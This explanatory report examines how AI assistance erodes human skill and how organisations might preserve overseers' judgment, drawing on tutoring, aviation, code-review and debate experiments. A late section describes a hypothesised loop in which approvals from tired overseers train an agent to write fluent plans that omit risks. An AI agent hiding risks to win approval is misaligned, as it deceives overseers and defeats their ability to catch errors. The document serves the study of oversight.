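None of these studies tested whether judging first preserves skill. The generation effect and the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues both suggest that it should help, though people in the experiment chose when to ask. In their model, working alone for one more minute of a 20-minute session with AI was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards.

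### Showing people how they use the AI

An organisation may not need to withdraw help at all. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the AI fully available and gave people feedback on how they were using it. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request.

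After each problem, some people saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. It never told them to ask for less help. Separately, some people earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

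| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person asked for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% CI 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% CI 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant only in the planned one-sided tests. After asking for one full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

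The benefit of feedback looks smaller when compared with the group without AI. When the groups are combined, people with feedback got about 66% of the test right, people with AI but no feedback got 60%, and those without AI got 65%. Feedback at best brought people back to the score they would have had without the assistant. There was also little harm to prevent, since the group with AI but no feedback did not do significantly worse than the group without AI. Maier and colleagues think this was because people had to ask explicitly for full answers, which fewer than 40% of the group with AI but no feedback ever did.

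The chess players knew the button was bad for them and still used it more and more. Feedback after each problem might work better than this general knowledge because it arrives just before the next choice. But the feedback study lasted one session, and people might learn to ignore such messages over 12 weeks.

The points reduced how often people used the assistant, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. This weakens the case for charging people for help. However, these points had no cash value, whereas each point in the puzzle experiment was worth 15 cents, so charging might still work if the stakes were higher.

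Feedback for the engineer would be easy to add to delayed assistance. A monthly message could show how many of the critic's findings the engineer had already recorded. The engineer would still have to make unaided judgments, because the feedback would be based on them.

### A worked schedule for one reviewer

Suppose the engineer's company adopts a new framework whose typical bugs the engineer doesn't yet know. The following schedule combines the better-supported parts of these rules. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested it.

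The signal for withdrawing or restoring help is the engineer's score on a monthly review of practice changes. Some of the changes contain 20 known serious bugs between them, and ten others contain none. The score is the number of those bugs the engineer identifies in verdicts recorded before the critic shows its full list. To get credit for a bug, the engineer has to say where it is and what would go wrong. Live changes don't count towards the score, because nobody knows how many bugs they contain.

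At first, the critic marks functions to check and gives a hint for each, though some marked functions have no bugs. If the engineer finds at least 16 bugs in a month and raises no more than two false alarms on the clean changes, the critic stops giving hints the next month. After another month at that standard, it stops marking functions too.

If the engineer finds ten bugs or fewer, the software restores the help it removed most recently. If the engineer finds 11 to 15, the help stays the same. After each practice verdict, the software takes the engineer through CoMeT's three rungs for any missed bug, then shows the answer.

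The critic runs on every live change. On at least 30% of changes, which the software picks at random, the engineer records a verdict before seeing the critic's list. This floor is close to the unaided share that kept skill at 80% in Huang and Vishnoi's model when skill decayed slowly. If the engineer and the critic still disagree after the engineer sees the list, a second reviewer decides.

The floor rises to 50% for a month after any score of ten or below. Under a purely contingent rule, a bad score would bring only more help, which suits a beginner. But an experienced reviewer's score may have dropped because the critic has been doing most of the reviewing, and more help alone would make that worse. The engineer therefore gets both more hints on practice changes and more live changes to judge first.

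Six months might go like this, assuming few false alarms:

| Month | Help before the practice verdict | Bugs found | Live changes judged first | Change for next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks and hints | 12 of 20 | 30% | None |
| 2 | Marks and hints | 16 of 20 | 30% | Hints go |
| 3 | Marks | 17 of 20 | 30% | Marks go |
| 4 | None | 9 of 20 | 30% | Marks return, floor rises |
| 5 | Marks | 16 of 20 | 50% | Marks go, floor returns to 30% |
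| 6 | None | 14 of 20 | 30% | None |

With only 20 bugs a month, luck will sometimes change the level of help. If an engineer finds each bug independently of the others, one who finds 80% on average will reach 16 in about 63% of months. One who finds 60% on average will reach 16 in only about 5% of months, but will score 10 or below in about 24% and get help back unnecessarily. These mistakes are tolerable because the next month's score can reverse them.

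## Can support be withdrawn from professionals during real work?

Yes, but in many live cases delaying the AI's help is safer than withholding it. Airlines already let pilots fly by hand with passengers aboard. In one flight-simulator experiment, ten minutes of manual work made people much better at catching the automation's later failures, but the experiment mainly tested attention. Nobody has shown that regular work without an AI tool preserves professional judgment, and in the Polish colonoscopy study frequent unaided work did not prevent a fall in detection.

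### What does withholding help cost?

When a professional works without a helpful tool, someone may be harmed. Going by the randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, a hospital that switched the AI off for practice would miss adenomas in about one extra patient in every 12 or 13. Many of those growths would be small and harmless. But the patients examined without AI would bear the risk, while the benefit would go to later patients whose doctors had kept up their skills. Teaching hospitals accept a similar trade when trainees treat patients, but a supervisor is usually there to step in.

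The harm depends on how many cases people handle alone. Suppose the engineer with the AI critic reviews 2,000 changes a year, one in 100 of which contains a serious bug. As in the earlier example, the engineer catches 60% of these bugs alone and 96% with the critic. If the engineer reviewed 5% of changes alone, those 100 changes would contain one serious bug on average, and its chance of getting through would rise by 36 percentage points. The company would release about one extra serious bug every three years. If the engineer reviewed 30% of changes alone, it would release about two extra a year. Two extra bugs a year might be tolerable in a photo app but not in an insulin pump.

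Delayed assistance avoids most of this harm in code review, because a code change can wait. A radiation treatment plan can also wait, even though the radiation itself is irreversible. Delay is a bigger problem in colonoscopy, because the patient may need a second procedure if an AI system finds a missed growth on the recording afterwards. The objection to withdrawing help is therefore strongest for work that people must do in real time.

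### Practising away from risky cases

Organisations can also have people practise where mistakes matter less, but each option leaves out something that makes real work difficult.

| Where people work without help | Risk to others | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | None | Real consequences, fatigue and surprise |
| Old cases with known outcomes | None | The usual rarity of errors, and any errors nobody ever found |
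| Low-stakes live cases | Small | The hard cases that most need skill |
| Live cases that a second reader checks | Small, if the check works | The knowledge that nobody else will catch a mistake |

Simulators suit code review better than flying, because the engineer sees the same screen in a simulation as in real work. But people may learn the exercises instead of the skill. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises in advance, so these may not reveal their true ability. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out.

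Low-stakes cases have a different weakness, in that they may not prepare people for difficult ones. A pilot can choose light traffic and good weather for manual practice but may have to take over in a storm. Likewise, an engineer who works without AI only on simple changes will get little practice at finding difficult bugs.

Having a second reader allows the first to practice on hard cases, but it takes up another person's time. The first reader may also be less careful, knowing that someone else will look.

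### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at monitoring automation. In three 30-minute flight simulator sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to catch any engine fault the automation missed.

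In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. People in another group did so only if they had been missing too many faults. The automation stayed on throughout for everyone else. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more of the automation's failures than before.

Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, reports figures from an earlier paper by the same researchers on an experiment with the same design. The 18 participants, who were not pilots, detected about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had a period of manual control detected about 62% afterwards, and it made little difference whether everyone took over or only the people who were doing badly. Experienced pilots also improved after a period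 of manual control, from a higher starting level.

The benefit faded as the automation stayed on. In another experiment, people took over once in the second session and again in the third, and their detection stayed above its original level.

These participants had probably not lost any skill. In a related experiment, people detected more than 75% of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves but only about 32% when they were backing up the automation. Forty minutes is too short to forget how to read a gauge, so the period of manual monitoring probably got them to look at it again. A manual period might also work for an engineer who has stopped searching beyond the critic's list. The experiment can't show whether this would restore judgment that had declined over several years.

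Frequent switching may also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's report, people could hand the steering to the automation for two minutes at a time, and those who switched more often performed worse. The analysis was preliminary, and people may have switched more because they were struggling.

### Which skills do pilots keep?

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, turned off. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

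The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. When they flew arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the computer and keep track of what came next.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
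| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Nearly all could operate the old equipment, so they had not simply forgotten which buttons to press.

Casner and colleagues then disabled the cockpit's warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots said that something was wrong in every case but one, but they often failed to work out what. When one altimeter lagged, the five pilots who did not compare it with the others all left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, notes that ice had disrupted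 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 before it crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on these faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may therefore keep their skills better, but those whose minds wandered may already have been weaker navigators. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much their skills had declined.

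Hand-flying skills may also fade somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments. The study reports that their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training.

An engineer who reviews code needs the thinking skills far more than hand control, which has almost no equivalent in the work. The instrument faults most closely resemble a bug that the critic misses. If engineers are like these pilots, they may still notice that a change looks odd long after they have become bad at working out why.

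### What do aviation regulators recommend?

Pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes of total flight time, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory.

The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually more often on ordinary flights, including whole departures and arrivals and potentially entire flights. The captain should decide case by case, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. No such evidence supports the illustrative 30% floor for the engineer.

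European guidance is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends manual flying in training and "when feasible" on ordinary flights. The agency wants airlines to carefully assess the conditions under which pilots practise with passengers aboard. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Neither regulator's guidance is binding.

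### Why do skilled people miss rare errors?

A good critic leaves few serious bugs for the engineer to find, and people often miss things that rarely appear. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

This can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each change looks, on a scale where sound changes average 0 and faulty ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects every change above some threshold. If a share $r$ of changes is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

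$$1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

When half of the changes are faulty, the threshold for rejecting a change is 1.5 and the reviewer misses 7% of the faults. When one in 100 is faulty, the threshold rises to 3.03 and the reviewer misses 51%. The reviewer can tell good code from bad as well as before, but needs stronger evidence to reject a change. This keeps total mistakes low, but it is a poor policy when a missed fault does far more damage than a false alarm.

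Airports deal with this by planting test cases. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the planted weapons. Because the airport knows where these are, it can measure detection during ordinary work. The planted images also make weapons seem less rare.

A company could plant bugs in code changes in the same way. In the model, planting bugs in four more of every 100 changes would lower the best threshold to 2.48, and the reviewer would miss 30% of faults instead of 51%. False alarms would rise from about one in 800 sound changes to one in 150. This works only if the planted bugs look like real ones. If the reviewer approves a planted bug, the software must also remove it before the change goes live.

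Planted bugs mainly measure and sustain attention. An engineer who can't recognise timing bugs will keep missing them, however alert they are. Showing the engineer each missed bug would teach them something, but a few bugs a month provide little practice.

If the critic's list includes the planted bug, the result measures the engineer and critic together. If the critic omits the bug, the result shows whether the engineer looks beyond the list. To measure unaided performance, the company has to plant bugs in changes that the engineer judges before seeing any list.

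### What gets in the way at work?

Productivity targets can leave no time for practice. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* followed a hospital group with five sites in North America through its first year of using an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. One administrator doubted that anyone could get approval for manual practice time when planning had become 15% faster. Another said that the board wanted productivity to rise by 20%.

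A little practice without the AI would reduce that gain only slightly. If the AI cuts planning time by 15% and staff make one plan in ten without it, the saving falls to 13.5%, provided they still work as fast by hand as they used to. But a target of a 20% saving leaves no room for practice, because staff would miss it even if they used the AI for every plan.

Staff may also find it hard to prove that they need the time. While the usual figures were still improving, one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, said they had become slower at working by hand. In an informal workshop exercise, a couple of them took longer than they used to when making a plan from scratch. This suggests a decline but doesn't measure it well enough to persuade a sceptical board.

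Some people practised anyway. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another did a weekly session by hand and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. A physicist ran a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the software's plan before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. This is an easy way to delay assistance, but it trains people to predict the AI, which may not be the same as judging what is best for the patient. These habits depended on individuals, and most colleagues did not adopt them. In later workshops, staff proposed holding monthly drills without AI and tracking completion on the hospital's existing quality dashboards.

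Monitoring can discourage practice too. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of more than 20 airlines in which respondents reported that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear small deviations will show up in the airline's flight data. Less experienced pilots also tend to practise less, although they may need it more. EASA wants airlines to use the same kind of data to check whether manual flying is causing problems, so an airline that follows its advice could easily deter the practice it wants to encourage.

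An engineer whose manager counts every missed bug would have the same reason to avoid working alone. The hospital group in the cancer-care study dealt with a similar worry by letting clinicians, but not managers, see the logs of who had changed a plan and why. A company could likewise keep practice results out of performance reviews but still use them to decide what help or training each engineer needs.

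Oversight can also be dull, and bored people may not check carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many checked every test individually, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Reviewers may accept unaided work more readily if it includes difficult cases that call for their judgment.

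### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

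These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and 12 months for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

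A separate duty of AI literacy applies more widely, but the amendment may have weakened it. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the provisional text changed "ensure" to "take measures to support". An ordinary company that uses AI to review its own code would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, so the literacy duty may be the only one that applies to its engineers.

None of these provisions requires overseers to practise or take tests without AI, although an organisation may need such tests to know whether its overseers are competent. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks more broadly for listing what overseers must do with little discussion of whether people can realistically do it.

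The FAA's guidance on manual flying is voluntary, but US regulations require airline training to include manually flown departures and arrivals, recovery from stalls, and flying by hand after the loss of reliable airspeed readings. Regulations also limit how long pilots can go without flying. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots may go almost two years before losing the right to fly alone in good visibility, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments, which relies more on the thinking skills that fade fastest.

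## Does fading help people who oversee models more capable than themselves?

Nobody knows, because no experiment has faded an AI's help for people who oversee a model more capable than they are. Removing the help completely would often be a mistake, since some of these people could never do the work alone. Reducing it to the least an overseer needs on each kind of case is more promising. The overseer's unaided verdicts can then also show whether the AI's help is any good.

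### Doing, checking and judging the help

Overseers may need three skills. The engineer with the AI critic may have to write code, find faults in AI-written code, and judge whether the critic's list of faults is sound. These skills roughly match the three ways Gaube and colleagues say an overseer can reduce harm: taking over, detecting errors, and knowing when to trust the AI.

People can sometimes check work they could not have done as well themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than AI models did. But when they critiqued a small model's answers to maths problems, they judged 53% of the problems correctly, compared with 46% for the model alone. They could see the model's work, so the 53% is a joint result of the people and the model.

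Knowing the subject still seems to help. McAleese and colleagues found that the programmers they hired to review code missed some bugs because they did not know the libraries it used. Experience also helped radiologists resist wrong advice in the mammogram experiment. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) reviews the literature on the skills that researchers need when they use AI. Domain expertise was the skill mentioned most often, though that is a count of opinions.

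None of this directly tests whether people who do a task better without AI help also catch more of an AI's errors. Researchers could score people working without help, then count how many planted errors each of them catches.

Expertise alone is not enough to reliably catch an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI system's ratings of the same videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a problem in the AI's output without changing their own rating.

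People may believe an answer they can't verify. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave students and university staff four maths problems. On the hardest, 48% answered correctly, but the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than believed it was right. This is weak evidence, because only 23 people took part in that round of the study and only those who had used ChatGPT were asked about their confidence.

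Working without the critic keeps only some of these skills in practice. Engineers who write or review code alone practise writing it or finding faults, but they don't practise judging the critic's list of faults. To practise that, they need to form their own view, compare it with the list, and then learn which faults were real. Delayed assistance, in which engineers see the critic's list only after doing their own review, would provide all of this if the code were old changes with known bugs.

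### Why the help can't always fade to nothing

A tutor can fade its help to zero because the student will eventually be able to solve the problems alone, but overseers of a stronger model may never reach that point. The reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals, yet AI critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

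The gap in accuracy between people and models can be wide even when the model is small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Individuals answered 44% correctly and the model 69%. The participants had no special training, so the result does not show how much practice could improve their accuracy.

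Practice can teach an engineer to recognise a timing bug, but it can't give them time to read ten times as much code or teach them every library an AI might use. An organisation that still faded AI help to zero would leave the engineer failing at cases that teach them little, and it would release more faults.

### What experiments on assisted oversight found

Researchers have mostly asked whether AI help makes people better judges while they have it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. On exam questions, people scored 75% with the model and 57% alone. The model scored 57% when asked directly and 66% with the best prompting method.

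Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and suggested that part of the gain might come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. On the exam questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, although harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unaided score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 57.2% means that $k$ is about 0.43. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on a share $c$ of questions, they score

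$$k + (1-k)c = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76.$$

Bowman's participants achieved almost exactly that. On a second task, answering questions about a long story in five minutes, they scored 77%, compared with the 72% predicted by the same calculation. They may have used a cleverer strategy there, since some of them asked the model for quotations that they could look up in the story.

Under this strategy, the person adds $k(1-c)$ to the model's score, which is 18 percentage points for Bowman's model but only two for a model that is right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also expect the human advantage to shrink as models improve.

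Other researchers trained models to write critiques for human reviewers. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues did it for realistic coding tasks in 2024. In the coding study, reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own, so much of their contribution came from judging the critic's work. The critic also exposed mistakes in earlier human ratings. When it objected to an answer that one person had rated flawless, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second raters marked such answers down that far only 6% of the time.

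In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. But when only one AI argued, judges agreed more with a stronger model whether or not it was right, which made them less accurate. The debaters could read a text that the judges could not, so the study tested a difference in information more than a difference in ability.

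In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without a hidden text. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate improved their accuracy, while hearing from a single AI did not. But they were still wrong about four times in ten, not much better than guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found that debate improved accuracy by 6.9%.

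The kind of help matters too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. When the fact-checker was least confident, seeing search results and quotations improved people's accuracy. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not improve accuracy, because people followed the AI when it was wrong.

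| Experiment | Help | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Chat with an unreliable model | 57% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | Chat with an unreliable model | 49% | 77% |
| Jain and colleagues, difficult fact checks | Search results and quotations | 69% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions where the AI was least confident | The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations | 28% | 38% |
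| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technologies | Debate between two AIs | 41% | 58% |

The 38% in the study by Xu and colleagues is barely above the AI's 37.7% on those questions. People improved by 17 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but any improvement where the suggestions were wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Did people judge better or worse alone afterwards?

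The main results of most of these experiments don't include a test of how well people judged alone after having help. Bowman and colleagues had everyone answer questions alone after the assisted ones, but hadn't tested them beforehand, so the scores can't show whether their unaided judgment changed. They also left out two of their ten participants for scoring 84% and 89% alone, well above the model. That made sense for an experiment on people who need help, but fading is meant to produce overseers like those two.

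Carro and colleagues tested some judges on a related question that the debate had not covered. The judges answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original questions before reading the debate. The difference could be due to chance, and the judges answered immediately after reading a debate on the same technology.

Jain and colleagues collected unaided judgments in several rounds from the same pool of people. Accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's work, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. These results are the best evidence from oversight research that help should change as people improve. They resemble the expertise reversal effect in tutoring.

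The cause of the improvement is unclear. Between these rounds, some people had worked with help and others without it. Less capable participants may have dropped out, and some people may have seen the same sentences before. To isolate the effect of help, researchers would need to randomly assign people to practise with or without it before the last round.

The clearest test of later unaided judgment comes from outside oversight research. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over a month. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The AI improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people had it. But accuracy on the new items fell 15.3 points from the first session to the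 last, and the whole decline came from fake items.

Results from the start of each session suggest that this was not a loss of skill. Before people had talked to the AI that day, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, and that difference could be chance (95% CI −15.3 to 1.7). If they had lost the skill, they should have done just as badly before using the AI. They may have been tired, or less willing to make an effort after the AI had done the work. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't rule out that the later items were harder.

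People were better at spotting fakes on their own if the AI tended to ask them guiding questions, and worse if it gave them the answer at the start. But the AI adapted to each conversation, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

### Fading to a floor of support

The engineer's schedule for learning a new framework ended with no help before each practice verdict. For bugs that the engineer can't reliably find alone, the fading could stop earlier, at a floor of support. Suppose the critic can offer four levels of help before the engineer gives a verdict:

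0. Nothing.
1. Evidence, such as test results and relevant documentation.
2. Marks on suspicious functions.
3. The full list of faults.

The company uses old changes with known bugs to measure how many bugs of each kind the engineer finds at each level. If $a(\ell)$ is the share found at level $\ell$, and $T$ is the share the company requires, the floor is the lowest level that meets the requirement:

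$$\ell_{\text{floor}} = \min\{\ell : a(\ell) \ge T\}.$$

Here is how it might work with a required share of 70%. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of bug | Nothing | Evidence | Marks | Full list | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input errors | 90% | 92% | 94% | 95% | Nothing |
| Timing bugs | 50% | 72% | 85% | 95% | Evidence |
| Cryptographic flaws | 5% | 10% | 25% | 95% | Full list |

AI help can fade completely for input errors. For timing bugs, the AI continues to provide evidence during live reviews, but the engineer keeps practising on old changes without it. If the engineer's unaided success rate on timing bugs rises from 50% to 70%, that help can fade completely too.

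For cryptographic flaws, however, the 95% reflects the critic's ability much more than the engineer's. The engineer is approving work they can't evaluate, a problem Yang and Ma call professional domain drift. Fading would help little here. The company needs a cryptographer, or at least another way to test the critic, and should not count the engineer's approval as an independent check.

The floor applies only to what the engineer sees before giving a verdict. On live changes, the critic still shows its full list afterwards.

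The fact-checking results suggest making evidence the first level, because it helped people without misleading them when the AI was wrong. But the evidence later stopped helping, so the company should measure the floor again every few months. The company should also include some practice changes where the critic's marks or list are wrong, because otherwise an engineer who accepts everything would get a perfect score.

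Practice on old changes becomes more important if the company sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues got their best results this way, with people judging about 15% of the sentences and the AI judging the rest. But overseers who see only the hardest cases will often fail, and may never practise on cases that are difficult but within their ability.

### Using the engineer to check the critic

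An overseer can notice that a better critic is failing without being able to match it. They only have to find some real bugs without its help. Suppose the engineer records $n$ real bugs before seeing the critic's list, and the list includes $m$ of them. If the two find bugs independently, the critic's overall catch rate is about

$$c \approx \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{with a standard error of } \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

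If the critic lists 54 of the engineer's 60 bugs, its estimated catch rate is 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. If the engineer's skill had halved, they would have found only 30 of those bugs, and the margin of error would grow to about 11 points. The check would still work, but the company would take longer to notice that the critic had got worse.

The larger problem is that people and AI systems tend to miss the same difficult bugs. Suppose there are 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. The critic finds all the easy bugs and half of the hard ones, so its true catch rate is 90%. The engineer finds 56 of the easy bugs and four of the hard ones. The critic found about 58 of those 60, so its catch rate looks like 97%. The engineer finds so few cryptographic flaws that the comparison is almost useless for them.

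The engineer can therefore check the critic only on the kinds of bug that the engineer can sometimes find alone. This is the best reason for a company to preserve an engineer's skill even when the critic is better at finding bugs. If the engineer stops finding timing bugs, the company also loses its independent evidence that the critic finds them.

When the engineer disagrees with the critic, the disagreement should lead to another check, not automatic acceptance of the engineer's verdict. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on roughly 30%. So when only one of them was right, it was the AI at least three times out of four. Overriding the AI at every disagreement would have made the results much worse.

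### When tired approvals become training data

Poor oversight can also affect the next model. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues described how this could happen. Overseers who are tired or out of practice quickly approve an AI agent's plans when the plans sound fluent. The developer treats these approvals as signs of success and trains the agent to get more of them. The agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

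An invented example shows how the training signal could reverse. Suppose an agent can describe a risky plan candidly or smoothly, leaving out the risk. Alert overseers approve 80% of the candid descriptions and 60% of the smooth ones. Tired overseers approve 70% and 90%. If a share $t$ of reviews comes from tired overseers, the approval rates are

$$\text{candid: } 0.8 - 0.1t, \qquad \text{smooth: } 0.6 + 0.3t.$$

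These are equal when $t$ is 0.5. If more than half of the reviews come from tired people, training on approvals favours the agent that hides the risk. The developer would see approval rates rise and might conclude that the agent had improved.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument for this loop on research on tired reviewers and on models trained on human ratings, but they did not measure the loop in a working system. The loop also depends on developers using overseers' approvals in training or evaluation, so an engineer who approves code at an ordinary company may have no influence on the next model.

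When approvals are used in training, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check them against independent measures of oversight quality. Planted errors would provide one such measure, and a developer could exclude approvals from any session in which the overseer missed several of them. First verdicts would also help, because an overseer who hasn't yet seen the agent's summary can't be swayed by its style. Unaided practice would improve these signals only if it improves people's judgment, and it wouldn't help an exhausted overseer, who needs a break instead.

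### Is human skill becoming unnecessary?

Preserving human skill may be a waste of effort if AI systems can check AI work better than people can. Strong evidence supports this view. Xu and colleagues had an algorithm choose between the human and AI answer to each question, based on how confident each was, which raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people of different backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

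Carro and colleagues found an even larger gap between models and people. Five commercial AI models chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people chose it 58% of the time after reading one. The comparison is unfair to people, because about half of them started with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Still, a company deciding between an untrained person and one of these models should choose the model.

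But someone still has to check whether the AI judges are reliable, and adding more of them may not help. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after it read debates, though this could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of copies of this model and instructed some members to hold false beliefs. When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Larger panels were no more accurate. Discussion did help larger panels of different models, which suggests that variety among judges matters more than their number.

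A person may provide some of that variety. On the sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Giving people those cases, along with search results and quotations, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%, removing nearly a third of the errors. People might add less if the AI were better.

Jain and colleagues also argue that people must stay involved because human values change and people are the authority on what they want. This is a good reason to keep consulting people, but a weaker reason to keep an engineer in practice at finding timing bugs, because that skill has little to do with values.

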